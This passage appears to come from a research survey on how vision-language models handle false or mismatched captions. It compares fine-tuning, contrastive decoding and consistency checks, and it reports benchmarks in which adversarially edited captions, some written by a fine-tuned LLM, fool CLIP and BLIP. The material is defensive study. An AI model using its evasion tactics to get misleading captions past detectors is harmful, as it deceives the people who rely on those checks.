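The gain carried over well to documents but much less to maths, which Deng and colleagues attribute to maths problems differing more from everyday photo questions. On web pages, fine-tuning helped LLaVA-NeXT-7B most when a Wikipedia passage replaced the page text. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy in that condition from 16.3% to 69.1%, while the instruction lowered it from 16.3% to 8.9%.

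Fine-tuning makes the models benefit less from correct text, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how often captions are false. On photos, fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT-7B gained 42.6 points with contradicting captions and lost 4.8 with matching ones. If every caption either contradicts or matches its photo, fine-tuning improves overall accuracy only when more than about 10% of captions are false. On documents, where the model lost 15.3 points with matching text, the threshold is about 32%.

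The text-only examples limit this loss. The other four kinds of training example all include a photo that contains the answer, so a model could get them right by ignoring every caption. It can't do that when there is no photo. This probably explains why the version trained without text-only examples rejected even helpful captions. With text-only examples included, LLaVA-NeXT-7B's text preference ratio was 60% for matching captions and 20% for contradicting ones, compared with about 86% for both before fine-tuning.

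Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned models on part of their MoGround dataset. For image questions, they either removed the caption or had a language model write a false one that changed only the detail the question asked about. For questions that only the text could answer, they kept both inputs and penalised the model for departing from its original behaviour. They then applied half of the resulting parameter change. When they applied one and a half times the full change, one model lost 10.3 points on general benchmarks.

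The next table compares this method with three alternatives that need no fine-tuning. It shows the average change in the flip rate, which is the share of correct answers that became wrong when the model also received the caption. The last column covers photo questions from an existing benchmark, paired with unrelated captions.

| Remedy | Ordinary captions | Tempting captions | Captions from another dataset |
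|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to judge from the image | +10% | +4% | −1% |
| Reasoning step by step | +57% | +20% | +158% |
| Contrastive decoding | −27% | −19% | +1% |
| Fine-tuning at half strength | −51% | −47% | −29% |

Contrastive decoding runs the model with and without the image and shifts the answer towards whatever the image added. Step-by-step reasoning made models easier to distract, perhaps because it gave them more chances to bring in details from the caption. The largest effect of this reasoning was on LLaVA-OneVision, whose flips on the captions from another dataset rose from 5 to 37.

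Fine-tuning lowered general accuracy by only 0.1 points on average. But the results varied between models, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's flip rate on tempting captions fell by just 4%. The method also never rewards a model for using a correct caption on a question that the image can answer, so it could have the same drawback that Deng and colleagues measured. The training captions were false, whereas the test captions simply didn't support any answer, so the 51% reduction can't be compared with LLaVA-NeXT-7B's recovery under contradicting captions.

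### Checking whether image and caption fit

A system can also check a caption before using it, for example by discarding any caption whose CLIP similarity to the image is below a threshold. CLIP is good at recognising captions swapped at random. Luo and colleagues found that, given a caption, it picked the original news photo over four random ones 97.4% of the time.

A false caption that is mostly true is much harder to detect. In *RoCOCO*, Park, Um and colleagues (2023) changed a single noun in each caption. In one example, they replaced "umbrella" with "gun" in a caption about "a woman holding a red umbrella" next to a tram, and the image-text model BLIP ranked the false caption above the true one.

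To choose which noun to replace, the team removed words from the caption $C$ and measured how far its vector moved:

$$EI(w) = 1 - \frac{g(C)\cdot g(C\setminus w)}{\|g(C)\|\,\|g(C\setminus w)\|}$$

Here $g$ is the text encoder and $C\setminus w$ is the caption without the word $w$. A low score means the word has little influence on the vector, so replacing it is less likely to lower the caption's similarity to the photo. "Umbrella" had a lower score than "tram", although a person would consider changing an umbrella to a gun quite important.

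The team added 25,000 altered captions to the 25,000 real ones for 5,000 photos and had 14 models choose the best caption for each photo. The table shows the percentage of photos for which each of three of these models chose a correct caption.

| Model | Real captions only | Noun replaced by a related word | Noun replaced by a word such as "gun" | Noun replaced by a random word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
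| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 56.0 | 43.1 | 46.5 | 41.4 |
| BLIP ViT-B | 81.9 | 59.3 | 67.8 | 48.4 |
| BLIP ViT-L | 82.4 | 70.5 | 72.4 | 64.6 |

With random replacements, BLIP ViT-B chose an altered caption for 44% of the photos. This test is harder than checking one caption because each photo has five altered captions, any of which can rank first. Many of the replacements also produced nonsense, such as "a war on bicycle".

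Changing more words made the captions easier to reject. CLIP ViT-L/14 lost 15.5% of its original score when two words were replaced at random, but only 5.3% when five were replaced. An attacker is therefore more likely to get a caption past a similarity check by keeping most of it true.

Park and colleagues then trained BLIP ViT-B with an extra penalty whenever a randomly altered caption was too similar to the photo or to the original caption, and a corresponding penalty for altered photos. Its score with random replacements rose from 48.4% to 68.2%, probably in part because the replacement words in the training captions came from the same vocabulary as those in the test.

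An attacker can also test many captions and use the one that works. In *Can LLMs Deceive CLIP?*, Ahn, Yun and colleagues (2025) created the MAC benchmark, in which a language model rewrites true captions. A rewritten caption counts as a success if CLIP scores it above the true one, the edits are small, and separate language models find that one caption does not entail the other. It must also follow the task's rules, which can exclude simple tricks such as adding "not".

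Llama-3.1-8B succeeded against CLIP on 6.9% of photos with one attempt per photo and 19.2% with four. This rose to 42.1% after the team trained it on its own successful captions. Captions selected for deceiving CLIP also worked against other models, succeeding on 29.4% of photos with SigLIP, 19.8% with BLIP, and 25.4% with NegCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to reject altered captions. Captions selected against NegCLIP itself succeeded on 40.8%.

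These rates may understate the problem for a system that uses a threshold. A false caption that scores higher than the true one will pass any threshold the true one passes, and some false captions that score slightly lower will too. But a lack of entailment doesn't prove a caption is false, since two captions can describe different true details of the same photo.

### Real photos with the wrong news captions

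A classifier can also detect edited text without the photo. For an earlier dataset, researchers created false news articles by replacing names. Luo and colleagues trained a classifier on only the names, and it picked the right article out of two 90% of the time. A system that used both text and photo scored 93%.

Their own NewsCLIPpings dataset removes this clue because every photo and caption is real. To make each mismatch convincing, they chose a wrong photo that closely matched the caption, had a similar caption of its own, showed the same person in another context, or showed a similar scene at another event. They then filtered the pairs until CLIP scored the right photo above the wrong one for only half of the captions.

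After training on all the available pairs, a CLIP-based classifier labeled 66.1% of a mixed test set correctly, where guessing would score 50%. People averaged 65.6% on a sample of 200 pairs, accepting 96% of the genuine pairs but spotting only 35% of the false ones.

The classifier caught more of the false pairs, 56%, but wrongly flagged 24% of the genuine ones. If 1% of the captions on a news site were false and the classifier performed equally well there, then out of 10,000 captions it would flag about 56 of the 100 false ones and about 2,400 of the 9,900 true ones, so almost all the flagged captions would be true.

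Judging many of the pairs requires outside knowledge, such as what a particular politician looks like. People were 58.9% accurate when they said a search engine would help and 76.0% accurate otherwise. More recent detectors use generative models. *Leveraging Chat-Based Large Vision Language Models for Multimodal Out-Of-Context Detection* (2024) describes training a chat-based model on NewsCLIPpings, and *Image-Text Out-Of-Context Detection Using Synthetic Multimodal Misinformation* (2024) uses the original pairs as prompts to generate synthetic images and captions that help with detection.

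### Finding the input that disagrees

A consistency check can detect a conflict between an image and a caption, but it can't determine which is wrong. With three inputs, a model can look for the one that disagrees with the other two. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) built this comparison into fusion models for three tasks, including recognising sentiment from video, sound and text.

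The defence adds a small network that compares the three inputs' feature vectors and outputs four probabilities, one for each input being the odd one out and one for all three being sound. The model also combines the inputs in four ways. The combinations $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ each leave out one input, and $e_4$ uses all of them. The final vector is

$$z = \sum_{i=1}^{4} o_i\,e_i$$

where $o_i$ is the corresponding probability. If the network is 90% sure that the sound is the odd one out, 90% of the weight goes to the combination of video and text.

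During training, the team altered one input at a time, optimising the change to mislead the current model. The added network learned to identify the altered input, and the fusion layers learned to give the right answer despite the change. The components that extract features from each input stayed fixed.

Without the defence, an optimised change to one input could override two intact ones. The defence outperformed earlier ones, some of them designed for noise and missing data, by 19.7 to 48.2% on object detection and 7.8 to 25.2% on action recognition, without reducing performance on unaltered inputs. The gain was smallest on sentiment analysis, at 1.6 to 6.7%, perhaps because words, voice and facial expression don't always convey the same feeling. This was also the only task with text, and the text attack replaced just one word per sentence.

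With only an image and a caption, there is no majority. A dog photo with a cat caption could be a true photo with a false caption or a misleading photo with a true caption. If neither input looks suspicious on its own, the best a system can do is to consider how often each source is wrong. Let $p_C$ be the share of captions that are false and $p_I$ the share of images that are false. If the two go wrong independently and exactly one is false in this case, the probability that it is the caption is

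$$\frac{p_C(1-p_I)}{p_C(1-p_I)+p_I(1-p_C)}$$

If 10% of captions and 1% of images are false, then when a caption and image conflict, the caption is the false one about 92% of the time. If captions and images are false equally often, the probability is 50%, and the conflict alone gives no reason to prefer either.

When an image and its caption disagree, a model can tell which is false from these two inputs alone if the false one shows signs of damage. Blur and noise are visible in the image itself, so a model can learn to give a damaged image less weight without checking it against the caption. A fluent false caption has no such signs, which is another reason a defence that works against corruption may fail against a mismatch.

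In some tasks, the system doesn't need to identify which input is false. If the question is what animal the photo shows, the photo determines the correct answer and the system can ignore the caption. It can't ignore the text in hateful memes, because the text is part of what it has to classify.

A third source can settle the conflict, provided the attacker doesn't control it too. An attacker who builds a phishing page writes its title, alt text and the rest of its code. If a detector counted each of these as independent evidence, the attacker could put the same false brand in all of them so that together they outweigh the screenshot.
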